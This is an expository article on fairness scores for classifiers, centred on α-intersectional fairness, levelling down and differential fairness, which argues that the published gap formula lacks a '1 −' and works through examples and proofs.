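# Fairness scores that weigh the worst-off group's performance against the gap between groups

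## Why put the worst-off group's performance and the gap between groups into one score?

A fairness score is a number that summarises how a classifier treats different groups of people. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications into safe and risky. Every real classifier makes mistakes, and these often affect some groups more than others. Most fairness scores measure only the gap between groups. A smaller number also measure how badly the classifier performs for the worst-off group, and use a weight to set how much each of the two measurements counts. One of these is α-intersectional fairness, which Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Fair Without Leveling Down*.

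### Performance, level and gap

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to flag patients who may have a disease, and later learns who had it. It can then count four kinds of case in each group, and these counts form the group's confusion matrix.

| | Ill, flagged | Ill, missed | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | 40 | 360 |
| Group B | 30 | 20 | 40 | 160 |

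The true positive rate is the share of ill patients whom the classifier flags. It flags 80 out of 100 in group A, or 0.80, and 30 out of 50 in group B, or 0.60. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags, which is 0.10 in group A and 0.20 in group B. The classifier makes the same number of mistakes in both groups, but group B is half the size, so its members are twice as likely to be affected by each kind of error.

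Group performance, m, is any such rate between 0 and 1, measured separately for each group, where higher is better. The true positive rate can be used as it is. A lower false positive rate is better, so Maheshwari and colleagues use one minus the rate, which gives 0.90 and 0.80 here. Group error, e, is one minus group performance.

The worst-off group is the one with the lowest performance under a given model, w, and the best-off group is the one with the highest, b. These labels describe the model's results for the groups, not their standing in society. The level is the worst-off group's error, 1 − w. The hospital's classifier has a true positive rate of 0.60 for the worst-off group and 0.80 for the best-off group, so its level is 0.40. The gap is either the difference between the two rates (0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20) or their ratio (0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75). A difference of 0 or a ratio of 1 means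 that the model performs equally well for every group.

### Intersectional groups

Comparing groups by gender and then by ethnicity can miss the people who are doing worst. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme case. Race (Black or white) and gender are independent, and each divides the population in half. A classifier gives a positive decision to every Black man and every white woman, but to no Black women or white men. Half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black people and half of the white people get a positive decision, so comparing by gender or race alone shows no gap.

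Real systems show milder versions. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess gender from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search a national collection of custody photographs. At one setting of the match threshold, 2.7% of searches for people who were not in the collection wrongly returned a candidate. The rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, and 5.5% for Black subjects and 0.04% for white subjects. The high rate for Black subjects came mostly from Black women, whose rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men.

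The same test shows that which group is worst off depends on the rate measured. At a stricter threshold, there were no false positives for any group, but the software found only 91.9% of the people who were in the collection, down from 99.0%. That rate was now lowest for Black men, at 83.0%. The Home Office reported in its *Summary* (2025) of the results that it had bought a new algorithm that can run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

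An intersectional group is one defined by several attributes together, such as Black women. Three categories of gender, two of race and two of age make twelve such groups, and each additional attribute with two values doubles that number.

### Differential fairness

With twelve groups there are 66 pairs to compare. Differential fairness (DF) reduces them to one pair, the best-off and the worst-off:

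DF = ln(b / w)

Differential fairness (DF) is 0 when all groups fare equally and grows without limit as the worst-off group's performance approaches zero. Foulds, Islam and colleagues built it from the 80% rule, a guideline in American employment law, in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018). Under that rule, a rate of favourable outcomes for a disadvantaged group that is less than 0.8 times an advantaged group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of exactly 0.8 corresponds to a DF of about 0.22.

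Their original version compares the groups' probabilities of every outcome, and including unfavourable outcomes can raise the score a lot. In their admissions example, the highest admission rate for any combination of race and gender is 93.1% and the lowest is 68.8%. The logarithm of the ratio between these rates is 0.30. The corresponding refusal rates are 6.9% and 31.3%, and the logarithm of their ratio is 1.51, so the score uses this larger figure. Maheshwari and colleagues use a general version that works on any measure of group performance, which is the version meant from here on.

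DF suits intersectional groups for two reasons. First, it doesn't depend on group size, whereas the measure that Kearns and colleagues proposed multiplies each group's disparity by its share of the population, which gives small minorities less weight. Second, the score for broader groups can't be higher than the score for the narrowest ones. The rate for all women, for example, is an average of the rates for the various groups of women, so it can't lie outside their range. In the admissions example, Foulds and colleagues get 1.51 for race and gender together, 0.87 for race alone and 0.23 for gender alone.

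### What goes wrong with the gap alone

Maheshwari and colleagues object that DF depends only on how the groups compare. They illustrate this with two models, measured here by true positive rate.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off group (w) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Best-off group (b) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Level (1 − w) | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Difference (b − w) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Ratio (w / b) | 0.83 | 0.68 |
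| DF | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Model 1 does better on every measure of the gap. It would pass a threshold of 0.8 on the ratio of the groups' performances, and model 2 would fail. The ratio of their errors also favors model 1, since the worst-off group's error is 1.25 times the best-off group's under model 1 and 7 times under model 2. But if these were screening tests, model 2 would find 15 more of every 100 ill people in the worst-off group and 35 more of every 100 in the best-off group, so both groups would seem to be better off with model 2.

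Replacing model 2 with model 1 would be a case of levelling down, which means reducing a gap by making one or more groups worse off without making any group better off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) explain how a developer might end up levelling down with a lung cancer screening tool that misses more cancers among Black patients than among white ones. The developer first changes some Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", choosing from those about whom the tool is least certain. This catches more cancers but causes some false alarms. At some point further changes would reduce accuracy too much, and part of the gap remains. The developer can still close it by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". The tool then misses more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient benefits.

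This happens in practice. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared a range of fairness methods with an unmodified classifier on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The methods narrowed the gaps between groups, but all the existing ones lowered accuracy even for the worst-off group. Only the researchers' own technique, which adds synthetic training images, raised it. In advertising, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to even out who sees certain ads. The system improved the settlement's compliance metrics, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

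### Why overall accuracy may not reveal it

A check on overall accuracy sometimes catches methods that narrow the gap between groups by making performance worse. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied a method that sets a separate decision threshold for each group to equalise error rates. On American census data, it lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both in the whole population and in the worst-off intersectional group. Among the cases where the method narrowed a gap by race or sex, only 1.7% stayed within one point of the ordinary model's accuracy, so an auditor with a one-point tolerance would have rejected nearly all of them.

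The check is much weaker when the damage falls on a few groups out of many. The slides for a talk that Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues gave on their paper start with a toy classifier that correctly classifies all 6 yellow ducks and 4 of 6 blue ones. After levelling down, it gets 4 of 6 right in each group, and overall accuracy drops noticeably, from 10 in 12 to 8 in 12. Later slides list false positive rates for eight groups: 0.20, 0.21, 0.38, 0.38, 0.38, 0.39, 0.39 and 0.40. Suppose a fairness method raises the two lowest rates to 0.30 and leaves the other six unchanged. Measured as one minus the false positive rate, the best-off group's performance falls from 0.80 to 0.70, while the worst-off group's stays at 0.60. The difference halves from 0.20 to 0.10 and DF drops from 0.29 to 0.15, but no group does better. If the groups are equal in size, the average false positive rate rises only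 from 0.341 to 0.365. If the two damaged groups together make up 5% of the population, it rises by about half a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise.

With k groups of equal size, a ten-point drop in one group's rate lowers the overall rate by 10/k points. That is five points with two groups, and about 0.6 with the sixteen groups that four binary attributes produce.

A harsher case in the slides shows why performance has to be measured so that higher is better. The lowest false positive rate rises from 0.20 to 0.30 and the highest from 0.40 to 0.50. (The group at 0.21 must get worse too, or it becomes the new best-off group.) Dividing the highest false positive rate by the lowest, as the slides do, makes this look like an improvement, because the ratio falls from 2.0 to about 1.7. With performance as one minus the false positive rate, b / w rises from 1.33 to 1.40 and DF gets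 worse, as it should. This convention stops DF from rewarding a loss that is equally large for both groups, but not from rewarding a loss that falls on the best-off group alone.

Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that fairness reports tend to reduce the groups' separate rates to a single measure of the gap between them, so a reader who has only that measure cannot tell whether any group's performance fell.

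### What goes wrong with the level alone

One remedy is to ignore the gap and score a model only by its performance on the worst-off group. Zietlow and colleagues recommend roughly this, with accuracy as the measure. The score then rises only if the model performs better on the worst-off group, so levelling down can't improve it.

But a score based only on the worst-off group's performance doesn't measure how well the model works for everyone else. A model with true positive rates of 0.65 and 0.66 has a level of 0.35, and so does model 2, with 0.65 and 0.95. The first model serves the two groups almost equally, but under model 2 an ill person in the worst-off group is seven times as likely to go undetected as one in the best-off group. Anyone accountable for unequal treatment, such as an employer subject to the 80% rule, needs to know which of the two models is in use.

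Raising the worst-off group's performance doesn't reliably shrink the gap either. When Zietlow and colleagues added synthetic images for two groups, men and women, the lower of the two accuracies rose from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the difference in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points. In another experiment, with four groups and more training data, the lowest accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the difference between men and women shrank from 22.0 to 12.3 points. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) finds that work on worst-case performance sometimes improves parity between groups but is not guaranteed to.

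A score based on the worst-off group's performance can also mislead, depending on which rate it uses. Zietlow and colleagues note that a classifier that flags everybody has a perfect true positive rate in every group. Adding a gap term does not fix this, because flagging everybody also reduces the gap to zero. Any score built on true positive rates therefore needs a separate check on false positives.

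### The general form

A blended score keeps both quantities and adds them:

score = α × level + (1 − α) × gap

A lower score is fairer. The weight α, from 0 to 1, is the share of the score that depends on the worst-off group's performance. If α is 0, the score depends only on the gap, so a model can improve it by levelling down. If α is 1, the score depends only on the worst-off group's performance, so the best-off group can pull ahead by any amount without affecting it. For values in between, better performance for the worst-off group can offset a wider gap, and α sets how much better it must be.

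If the gap is measured as a difference, model 1 scores 0.50α + 0.10(1 − α) and model 2 scores 0.35α + 0.30(1 − α). The scores are equal at α = 4/7, or about 0.57. Model 1 counts as fairer below that weight, and model 2 above it. The crossing point depends on how one measures the gap, and α-intersectional fairness uses a ratio of group errors instead of a difference.

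## How is α-intersectional fairness calculated?

α-intersectional fairness (IFα) is the highest score among all pairs of groups, where each pair's score is α × level + (1 − α) × gap. The published formula for the gap is reversed, so it is highest when the two groups fare equally well. Subtracting it from 1 corrects this. The published explanations fit the corrected formula, but the published result tables fit the uncorrected one.

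### The score for one pair of groups

Maheshwari and colleagues write the score for two groups, g and g′, as

Iα(g, g′) = α × Δabs + (1 − α) × Δrel

Δabs is the level, which is the error of whichever group does worse. Δrel is the gap term. In the published paper it is

Δrel = (1 − higher performance) / (1 − lower performance)

or in other words the smaller error divided by the larger one.

A high score is supposed to mean an unfair model. Maheshwari and colleagues call a model (α, γ)-intersectionally fair if its score at weight α is no higher than γ, and their tables mark lower scores as better. The level fits this, since it rises with the worse-served group's error. The printed gap term doesn't fit, because it equals 1 when the two errors are equal and falls towards 0 as the better-served group's advantage grows.

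The correction is to subtract the ratio from one:

corrected gap term = 1 − (1 − higher performance) / (1 − lower performance)

The term is now 0 when the groups perform equally, and it rises towards 1 as the gap between them grows. The numbers for the two models compared earlier are as follows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off group's error (1 − w) | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Best-off group's error (1 − b) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
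| Printed gap term | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Corrected gap term | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Score at α = 0.5, printed | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Score at α = 0.5, corrected | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The corrected gap term is the share of the worse-served group's errors that would disappear if the classifier worked as well for that group as for the other. Model 2 misses 35 of every 100 ill people in the worst-off group and 5 of every 100 in the best-off group. If it missed only 5 in each, 30 of the 35 misses, or 86%, would disappear. For model 1, the same calculation gives 10 out of 50, or 20%.

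With w and b for the lower and higher performance, the corrected score for a pair is

α(1 − w) + (1 − α)(1 − (1 − b)/(1 − w))

Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so the score does too. Groups that perform equally score 0 only if they also have no errors, because the score still depends on how well they perform. If neither group has any errors, the ratio is 0/0 and the formula is undefined, and the sensible convention is to set the score to 0. The case where only the best-off group has no errors is more awkward, because the gap term is then 1 however small the other group's error is, so performances of 0.99 and 1.00 count as the widest possible gap.

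### From pairs to a single score

The model's score is the highest score of any pair:

IFα = the maximum of Iα(g, g′) over all groups g and g′

Comparing every pair of twelve groups takes 66 comparisons, but Proposition 1 in the paper states that the pair made up of the worst-off and best-off groups always has the highest score. One can therefore measure every group's performance, pick out w and b, and apply the formula once.

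Maheshwari and colleagues print no proof of Proposition 1, but for the corrected formula it is short. Call the larger error in a pair p and the smaller one q. The pair's score is

αp + (1 − α)(1 − q/p)

A larger p can only raise the score, since it increases the level and shrinks the ratio q/p. A smaller q also shrinks the ratio, without changing the level, so it too can only raise the score. Replacing the worse-served member of any pair with the worst-off group, and then the other member with the best-off group, therefore cannot lower the score. So no pair scores higher than the worst-off group paired with the best-off group.

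Maheshwari and colleagues considered using the average performance of the two groups as the level, instead of the worse one, but rejected it because Proposition 1 would no longer hold. For example, at a high weight of α = 0.9, groups with errors of 0.5 and 0.4 have an averaged level of 0.45, a corrected gap term of 0.2 and a score of 0.425. Two groups that both have an error of 0.5 score higher, at 0.45, so the worst-off and best-off groups would no longer be the pair that determines the overall score.

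By Proposition 1, only the worst-off and best-off groups affect the score. A model can get better or worse for the other ten of the twelve groups without changing IFα, as long as none of them becomes the new worst-off or best-off group. Differential fairness (DF) has the same property.

### Coarser groups

By Proposition 2, if a model's score is at most γ for the groups defined by all the attributes together, it is also at most γ for the groups defined by any selection of those attributes. For example, a model that scores at most γ on groups defined by gender, race and age also scores at most γ on groups defined by gender alone.

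Maheshwari and colleagues follow Foulds and colleagues' proof for DF, which relies on a broader group's rate being an average of the narrower groups' rates. Merging groups therefore never lowers w or raises b. By the argument for Proposition 1, raising w or lowering b cannot increase the score.

Suppose a screening test gives these results among people who are ill.

| | Ill | Found | True positive rate |
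|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 45 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Women 45 and over | 300 | 240 | 0.80 |
| Men under 45 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 |
| Men 45 and over | 200 | 180 | 0.90 |

The test finds 300 of 400 ill women and 320 of 400 ill men. By age, it finds 200 of 300 ill people under 45 and 420 of 500 aged 45 or over. At α = 0.5, the corrected formula gives these scores.

| Groups defined by | w | b | Level | Gap term | Score |
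|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and age | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.575 |
| Age | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.427 |
| Gender | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.225 |

The guarantee holds in only one direction. A score of 0.225 for gender can't be used to judge how well the test works for women under 45, for whom it misses 40 of every 100 cases.

It also depends on the measure of performance. Maheshwari and colleagues state the proposition for any measure between 0 and 1, but the proof only works for measures that average in the way described. Accuracy, the true positive rate and the false positive rate all do, but balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, doesn't. Suppose a classifier flags everyone in a group of 99 ill people and 1 healthy person, and no one in a group of 1 ill person and 99 healthy people. Balanced accuracy is 0.50 in each group. When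 the groups are combined, the classifier is right about 99 of the 100 ill people and 99 of the 100 healthy people, so balanced accuracy is 0.99. With a measure like this, a coarser grouping can produce a higher score than the finer one.

### Why a ratio of errors?

Maheshwari and colleagues give three arguments for measuring the gap as a ratio rather than a difference, but none of them fits the formula very well.

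One argument for using a ratio instead of a difference is about scale. Suppose the worst-off and best-off groups' performances are 0.01 and 0.02 under one model, and 0.1 and 0.2 under another. The difference is ten times larger for the second model, although the best-off group does twice as well as the worst-off under both. A ratio of performances would treat the models alike, but IFα uses a ratio of errors, which are 0.99 and 0.98 for the first model and 0.9 and 0.8 for the second. The corrected gap terms are therefore 0.01 and 0.11, almost the same as the differences. The argument works only if 0.01, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.2 are the errors themselves.

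They also point out that using a ratio matches the 80% rule, but that rule too compares performances. If the favourable outcome rates are 0.90 and 0.95, their ratio is about 0.95, which passes the rule, while the ratio of the corresponding errors, 0.05 and 0.10, is 0.5.

When the gap is measured as a difference, the model with the better worst-off group can still get the higher score at α = 0.5. In the paper's own example, model 1 scores 0.30 and model 2 scores 0.325, although model 2 is better for the worst-off group. This contradicts the paper's remaining argument, which is that with a difference, the model with the better worst-off group would always get the lower score at that weight. The score at α = 0.5 simplifies to 0.5 + 0.5b − w, so a one-point gain for the worst-off group offsets a gain of up to two points for the best-off group.

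There are still reasons to use the ratio of errors, though they are not the ones the paper gives. It is easy to interpret as a share of avoidable errors, and it picks up differences between groups that all do well.

### Checking the printed formula against the paper's example

The two formulas differ only by a "1 −". The easiest way to test which one fits the rest of the paper is to use the example of the two models, where Maheshwari and colleagues report that the ranking switches at α = 0.81.

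Under the corrected formula, model 1 scores

0.50α + 0.20(1 − α) = 0.20 + 0.30α

and model 2 scores

0.35α + 0.857(1 − α) = 0.857 − 0.507α

The two models' scores are equal when 0.807α = 0.657, which gives α ≈ 0.814. Below that weight, model 2 has the higher score and counts as less fair, and above it model 1 does. This agrees with the paper, where the model with the higher DF counts as less fair below 0.81.

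Under the printed formula, model 1 scores 0.80 − 0.30α and model 2 scores 0.143 + 0.207α. The two scores would be equal only at α ≈ 1.30, which is outside the permitted range, so model 2 gets the lower score at every permitted weight.

Other ways of measuring the gap produce a switch, but at a different weight.

| Gap measured as | Model 1 | Model 2 | Scores are equal at |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − b)/(1 − w), as printed | 0.80 | 0.14 | no weight |
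| 1 − (1 − b)/(1 − w), corrected | 0.20 | 0.86 | α = 0.81 |
| (1 − w)/(1 − b) | 1.25 | 7.00 | α = 0.97 |
| b − w | 0.10 | 0.30 | α = 0.57 |
| 1 − w/b | 0.17 | 0.32 | α = 0.50 |
| ln(b/w), which is DF | 0.18 | 0.38 | α = 0.57 |

Only the corrected formula gives 0.81, so it is very likely the one that Maheshwari and colleagues used for this example.

### Checking it against the two propositions

Proposition 1 fails under the printed formula. Take α = 0.5 and groups with performances between 0.50 and 0.60.

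| Performances of the pair | Corrected score | Printed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 and 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.55 and 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The pair with the widest gap scores highest under the corrected formula, as the proposition requires, but lowest under the printed one. The printed formula gives the highest score to two groups that both perform at 0.50.

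Read literally, the printed definition has a stranger result. It takes the maximum over all g and g′ and does not require them to be different groups. When the worst-off group is paired with itself, the level is 1 − w and the gap term is 1. No other pair can exceed either number, so this one always sets the score:

α(1 − w) + (1 − α) = 1 − αw

The best-off group no longer appears in the formula. At α = 0, where only the gap should count, every model scores 1. Under the corrected formula, pairing a group with itself doesn't cause this problem, because the gap term is then 0.

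Requiring the two groups to be different doesn't fix the printed version. For any given worse-served group, the printed score is highest when that group is paired with the one just above it in the ranking. The maximum therefore always falls on two neighbours. It can fall on the worst-off and best-off groups only if there are just two groups or every group in between is tied with one of them.

If one instead drops the maximum and applies the printed formula directly to the worst-off and best-off groups, Proposition 2 fails. In the screening example, the printed score at α = 0.5 is 0.325 for gender and age together, but 0.407 for age alone and 0.525 for gender alone. Gender alone gets the worst score of the three, even though its two groups are the closest.

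Maheshwari and colleagues claim that IFα never rises, at any weight, when a change helps both groups and helps the worst-off group at least as much as the best-off one. This is false under both the printed and the corrected formula. If performances rise from 0.50 and 0.60 to 0.60 and 0.70, the corrected gap term increases from 0.20 to 0.25, because the same ten-point gain removes a larger share of the best-off group's errors. The score then rises at weights below 1/3. Under the printed formula, if only the worst-off group improves, from 0.50 to 0.60, the gap term increases from 0.80 to 1 and the score rises at any weight below 2/3.

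### How the formula changed between versions

Maheshwari and colleagues posted the paper online on 21 May 2023 and revised it on 7 November. The May version has "1 −" in front of its ratio but puts the larger quantity on top. The gap term is therefore correctly 0 for equal groups but wrongly negative for all others, so the score falls as the gap widens. The November version has the ratio the right way up but lacks the "1 −", probably because the revision fixed one mistake and introduced another.

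The paper by Maheshwari and colleagues appeared in December 2023 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. In February 2026, its record in the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, listed no erratum, and the November revision was still the latest version of the preprint.

Later work repeats the formula as printed. *Measuring and Mitigating Allocation Unfairness Across the Machine Learning Pipeline* (Maheshwari, 2024), a doctoral thesis defended in March 2024, includes the same gap term, both propositions and the figure of 0.81. *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2024), which appeared two months later, also gives the formula without the "1 −". A workshop abstract from the same project, *Leveling up in Intersectional Fairness*, describes a different way to combine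 relative and absolute performance, called Fβ differential fairness. It uses a weighted harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays closer to the smaller of two numbers.

The 2023 paper contains other slips. According to the text, a good measure should show more unfairness when a change harms both groups but harms the worst-off group more, yet the inequalities beside it show both DF and IFα falling. Another slip affects anyone trying to reproduce the experiments. For false positives, performance should be one minus the false positive rate, but the formula in the experimental section is one minus the share of ill people whom the classifier fails to flag, which is the true positive rate. Maheshwari and colleagues repeat this mistake in 2024.

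Despite these slips, the missing "1 −" seems to be more than a typing error, because the scores in the result tables fit the printed formula when it is applied to the worst-off and best-off groups. The code that produced those scores, which Maheshwari and colleagues place in a public repository called BenchmarkingIntersectionalBias, therefore probably lacks the "1 −" too.

The corrected formula is a better definition of IFα than the printed one because it matches the score's stated purpose and the worked example, and makes both propositions true for the rates the paper uses. From here on, IFα means the corrected formula, and published scores are labelled as following the printed one.

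## Can any weight stop the score from rewarding levelling down?

No weight below 1 can stop a blended score from rewarding levelling down, because the score improves when only the best-off group gets worse. At a weight of 1 the score doesn't change, so the loss still doesn't count against the model. Raising the weight reduces how much harm to the worst-off group a narrower gap can offset, but only a weight of 1 reduces it to zero. Maheshwari and colleagues don't give any of the derivations below, which need only the formulas and some algebra.

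### When the gap is a difference

Putting the level and the difference into the general form and collecting terms gives

α(1 − w) + (1 − α)(b − w) = α − w + (1 − α)b

The weight α no longer appears in the worst-off group's term. An extra point of w (0.01) lowers the score by a point whether α is 0.1 or 0.9, because w has a weight of α in the level and 1 − α in the gap, which add up to 1. The choice of α therefore sets how heavily the best-off group's performance counts against the model, from fully at α = 0 to not at all at α = 1, and it is a little misleading to think of α as the importance of the worst-off group.

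If a change raises w by x and b by y, the score improves only if

x > (1 − α)y

So when both groups gain, the score improves only if the rise in the worst-off group's performance, w, is more than 1 − α times the rise in the better-off group's, b. Moving from model 1 (0.50 and 0.60) to model 2 (0.65 and 0.95) raises w by 0.15 and b by 0.35, so model 2 counts as fairer only when α is above about 0.57.

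The same rate applies to losses. If the best-off group loses ten points, the worst-off group can lose up to five at α = 0.5, or up to one at α = 0.9, before the score gets worse.

### When the gap is a ratio of errors

For the corrected formula, the partial derivatives give the rate at which the score changes when one performance rises slightly and the other stays the same:

∂IFα/∂w = −α − (1 − α)(1 − b)/(1 − w)²

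∂IFα/∂b = (1 − α)/(1 − w)

The first is negative, so raising w improves the score, except when α = 0 and the best-off group has no errors, because the gap term then stays at 1 whatever w is. The second is positive when α is below 1 and zero when α = 1. At any α below 1, therefore, a gain for the best-off group alone makes the score worse, and a loss makes it better. Suppose model 2's best-off group falls from 0.95 to 0.75 and its worst-off group stays at 0.65. The test now misses 20 more of every 100 ill people in the best-off group and helps nobody, yet the score improves from 0.60 to 0.32 at α = 0.5 and from 0.40 to 0.34 at α = 0.9.

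Dividing the second derivative by the size of the first gives the exchange rate, which is the number of points the worst-off group must gain to offset a one-point gain for the best-off group:

(1 − α)(1 − w) / (α(1 − w)² + (1 − α)(1 − b))

Unlike the rate for the difference form, this one depends on how well the groups are already doing.

| Weight | Difference form | Corrected formula, near model 1 | Corrected formula, near model 2 |
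|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 3.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 2.03 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

Near model 2, at α = 0.5, a one-point loss for the best-off group offsets a loss of about two points for the worst-off group. Suppose model 2's worst-off group loses 12 points and its best-off group loses 10, leaving them at 0.53 and 0.85. The gap between them grows from 0.30 to 0.32, yet the corrected score improves from 0.60 to 0.58, because the ratio of the worst-off group's error to the best-off group's falls from 7 to about 3. The score should get worse after such a change, but it does so only at weights above 0.59.

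The two forms of the score can also rank models differently at the same weight. The gap terms of models 1 and 2 differ by 0.66 under the corrected formula but by only 0.20 in the difference form. The worst-off group's performance therefore needs a larger weight to outweigh the gap under the corrected formula, and the ranking switches at 0.81 instead of 0.57. At α = 0.75, the highest weight that Maheshwari and colleagues recommend, model 2 counts as fairer in the difference form, but model 1 counts as fairer under the corrected formula.

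The printed formula behaves differently again. Its derivative with respect to w is

−α + (1 − α)(1 − b)/(1 − w)²

and this can be positive, which explains why helping the worst-off group made the score worse in the earlier example. Harming it can also make the score better. If model 1's worst-off group falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the printed score at α = 0.5 improves from 0.65 to 0.63. The printed formula does penalise a loss for the best-off group alone, but only because it treats a wider gap as fairer.

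### When the weight changes the verdict

Suppose model A has a smaller gap between groups than model B, but A's worst-off group does worse than B's. Then A's best-off group also does worse than B's.

The first half follows from the definition of a better level. For the second half, suppose that A's best-off group did at least as well as B's. Since A's worst-off group does worse than B's, A's gap would then be at least as wide as B's, which contradicts the assumption. The proof works for any gap measure that never shrinks when b rises and never grows when w rises, including the difference, differential fairness (DF) and the corrected gap term.

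If one model has both the higher worst-group performance and the narrower gap, it scores higher at every weight between 0 and 1. The weight can therefore reverse a ranking only when one model has the higher worst-group performance and the other has the narrower gap. In that case, the model with the narrower gap always performs worse for both the worst-off and the best-off group. The table compares various models with model 2 (0.65 and 0.95) under the corrected formula.

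| w and b | Level | Gap | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | Worse | Narrower | Model 2 only above α = 0.81 |
| 0.64 and 0.75 | Worse | Narrower | Model 2 only above α = 0.98 |
| 0.50 and 0.94 | Worse | Wider | Model 2 at every weight |
| 0.70 and 0.90 | Better | Narrower | The other model at every weight |
| 0.65 and 0.75 | Same | Narrower | The other model below α = 1, a tie at 1 |

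The switching weight is the difference between the two gap terms, divided by the sum of that difference and the difference between the two levels. It approaches 1 as the levels get closer together, so any fixed weight below 1 will reward levelling down in some cases. The model with 0.64 and 0.75 performs worse than model 2 for both the worst-off and best-off groups, but it scores as fairer at any weight up to 0.98.

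The fourth row contradicts a claim in the paper. Maheshwari and colleagues write that each model scores higher at some weight unless both groups gain or both lose, with the worst-off group's change at least as large as the best-off group's. But if the worst-off group gains and the best-off group loses, the gap also narrows, so no weight can reverse the models' ranking.

### What a weight of 1 achieves

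In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne define Weak Pareto as the rule that an outcome is better if every person gets more from it, and they call the rule extremely plausible. Applied to groups, a blended score satisfies it only at α = 1, where the score rises whenever every group gains because the lowest performance must rise. At any lower weight, a large enough gain at the top can widen the gap so much that the score falls despite a small gain at the bottom.

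*On the possibility of Paretian egalitarianism* (2004) reaches a similar result for theories that promote equality only when doing so doesn't conflict with efficiency. Given some widely accepted assumptions, certain versions of these theories are incoherent, and the coherent ones focus entirely on the worst-off person affected, as leximin does. Leximin compares the worst-off first, then the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. One way to avoid this result, according to the paper, is to give up contraction consistency, the assumption that, roughly, the best option stays best when some of the others are no longer available.

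A weight of 1 is weaker than leximin because it has no rule for ties. It scores 0.65 and 0.75 the same as 0.65 and 0.95, whereas leximin ranks the second pair higher. The lack of a tie rule may matter less in training than in scoring. *M²FGB* (2025), which trains models to minimise the highest loss of any group, notes that in convex settings the solution never hurts a privileged group unless the unprivileged group gains. (In a convex problem, any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall.) That guarantee doesn't hold for deep neural networks.

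A weight of 1 also limits the gap to some extent. In *Alpha and Prejudice*, where α is a minimum group size, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out that no two groups' accuracies can differ by more than the worst-off group's error. The same holds for any rate between 0 and 1, so raising w from 0.50 to 0.65 lowers the maximum possible gap from 0.50 to 0.35. The actual gap can still grow while staying below that maximum, as it does between models 1 and 2. The ratio of errors has no such limit.

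### The worst-off group may not be the same group

A model that is "lower at both ends" has a lower worst performance and a lower best performance than another model, but different groups may hold those positions under each model. This makes no difference for models 1 and 2. Model 1's best performance, 0.60, is below model 2's worst, 0.65, so every group does better under model 2. When two models' ranges overlap, some groups may do better under the model that is lower at both ends.

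| | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients under 45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Patients 45 and over | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Worst-off group (w) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Best-off group (b) | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Model 4 has a higher w and a higher b than model 3, but patients aged 45 and over do ten points worse under it. Replacing model 4 with model 3 wouldn't be levelling down, since the older patients would gain. IFα can't reflect that gain because it depends only on w and b. Model 3 scores as fairer when α is below 0.78, and model 4 does when α is above it.

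Two kinds of dominance separate these cases. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if no named group does worse and at least one does better. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) defines it this way for groups' risks. Suppes (1966), in *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles*, calls this the principle of unanimity and remarks that an administrator who violated it "would be stoned out of office". He then defines a broader relation between two people's outcomes, "more just than", which also allows the two people to swap places before the comparison. In the table, model 4 beats model 3 after such a swap, because the younger patients' 0.90 under model 4 is higher than the older patients' 0.70 under model 3, and the older patients' 0.60 under model 4 is higher than the younger patients' 0.50 under model 3.

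This relation is now called Suppes-Sen dominance, after Suppes and the economist Amartya Sen. Saposnik (1983), in *On evaluating income distributions*, showed that it is equivalent to comparing incomes by rank, the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. Pareto dominance implies dominance by rank, but not the other way round, and models 3 and 4 show why.

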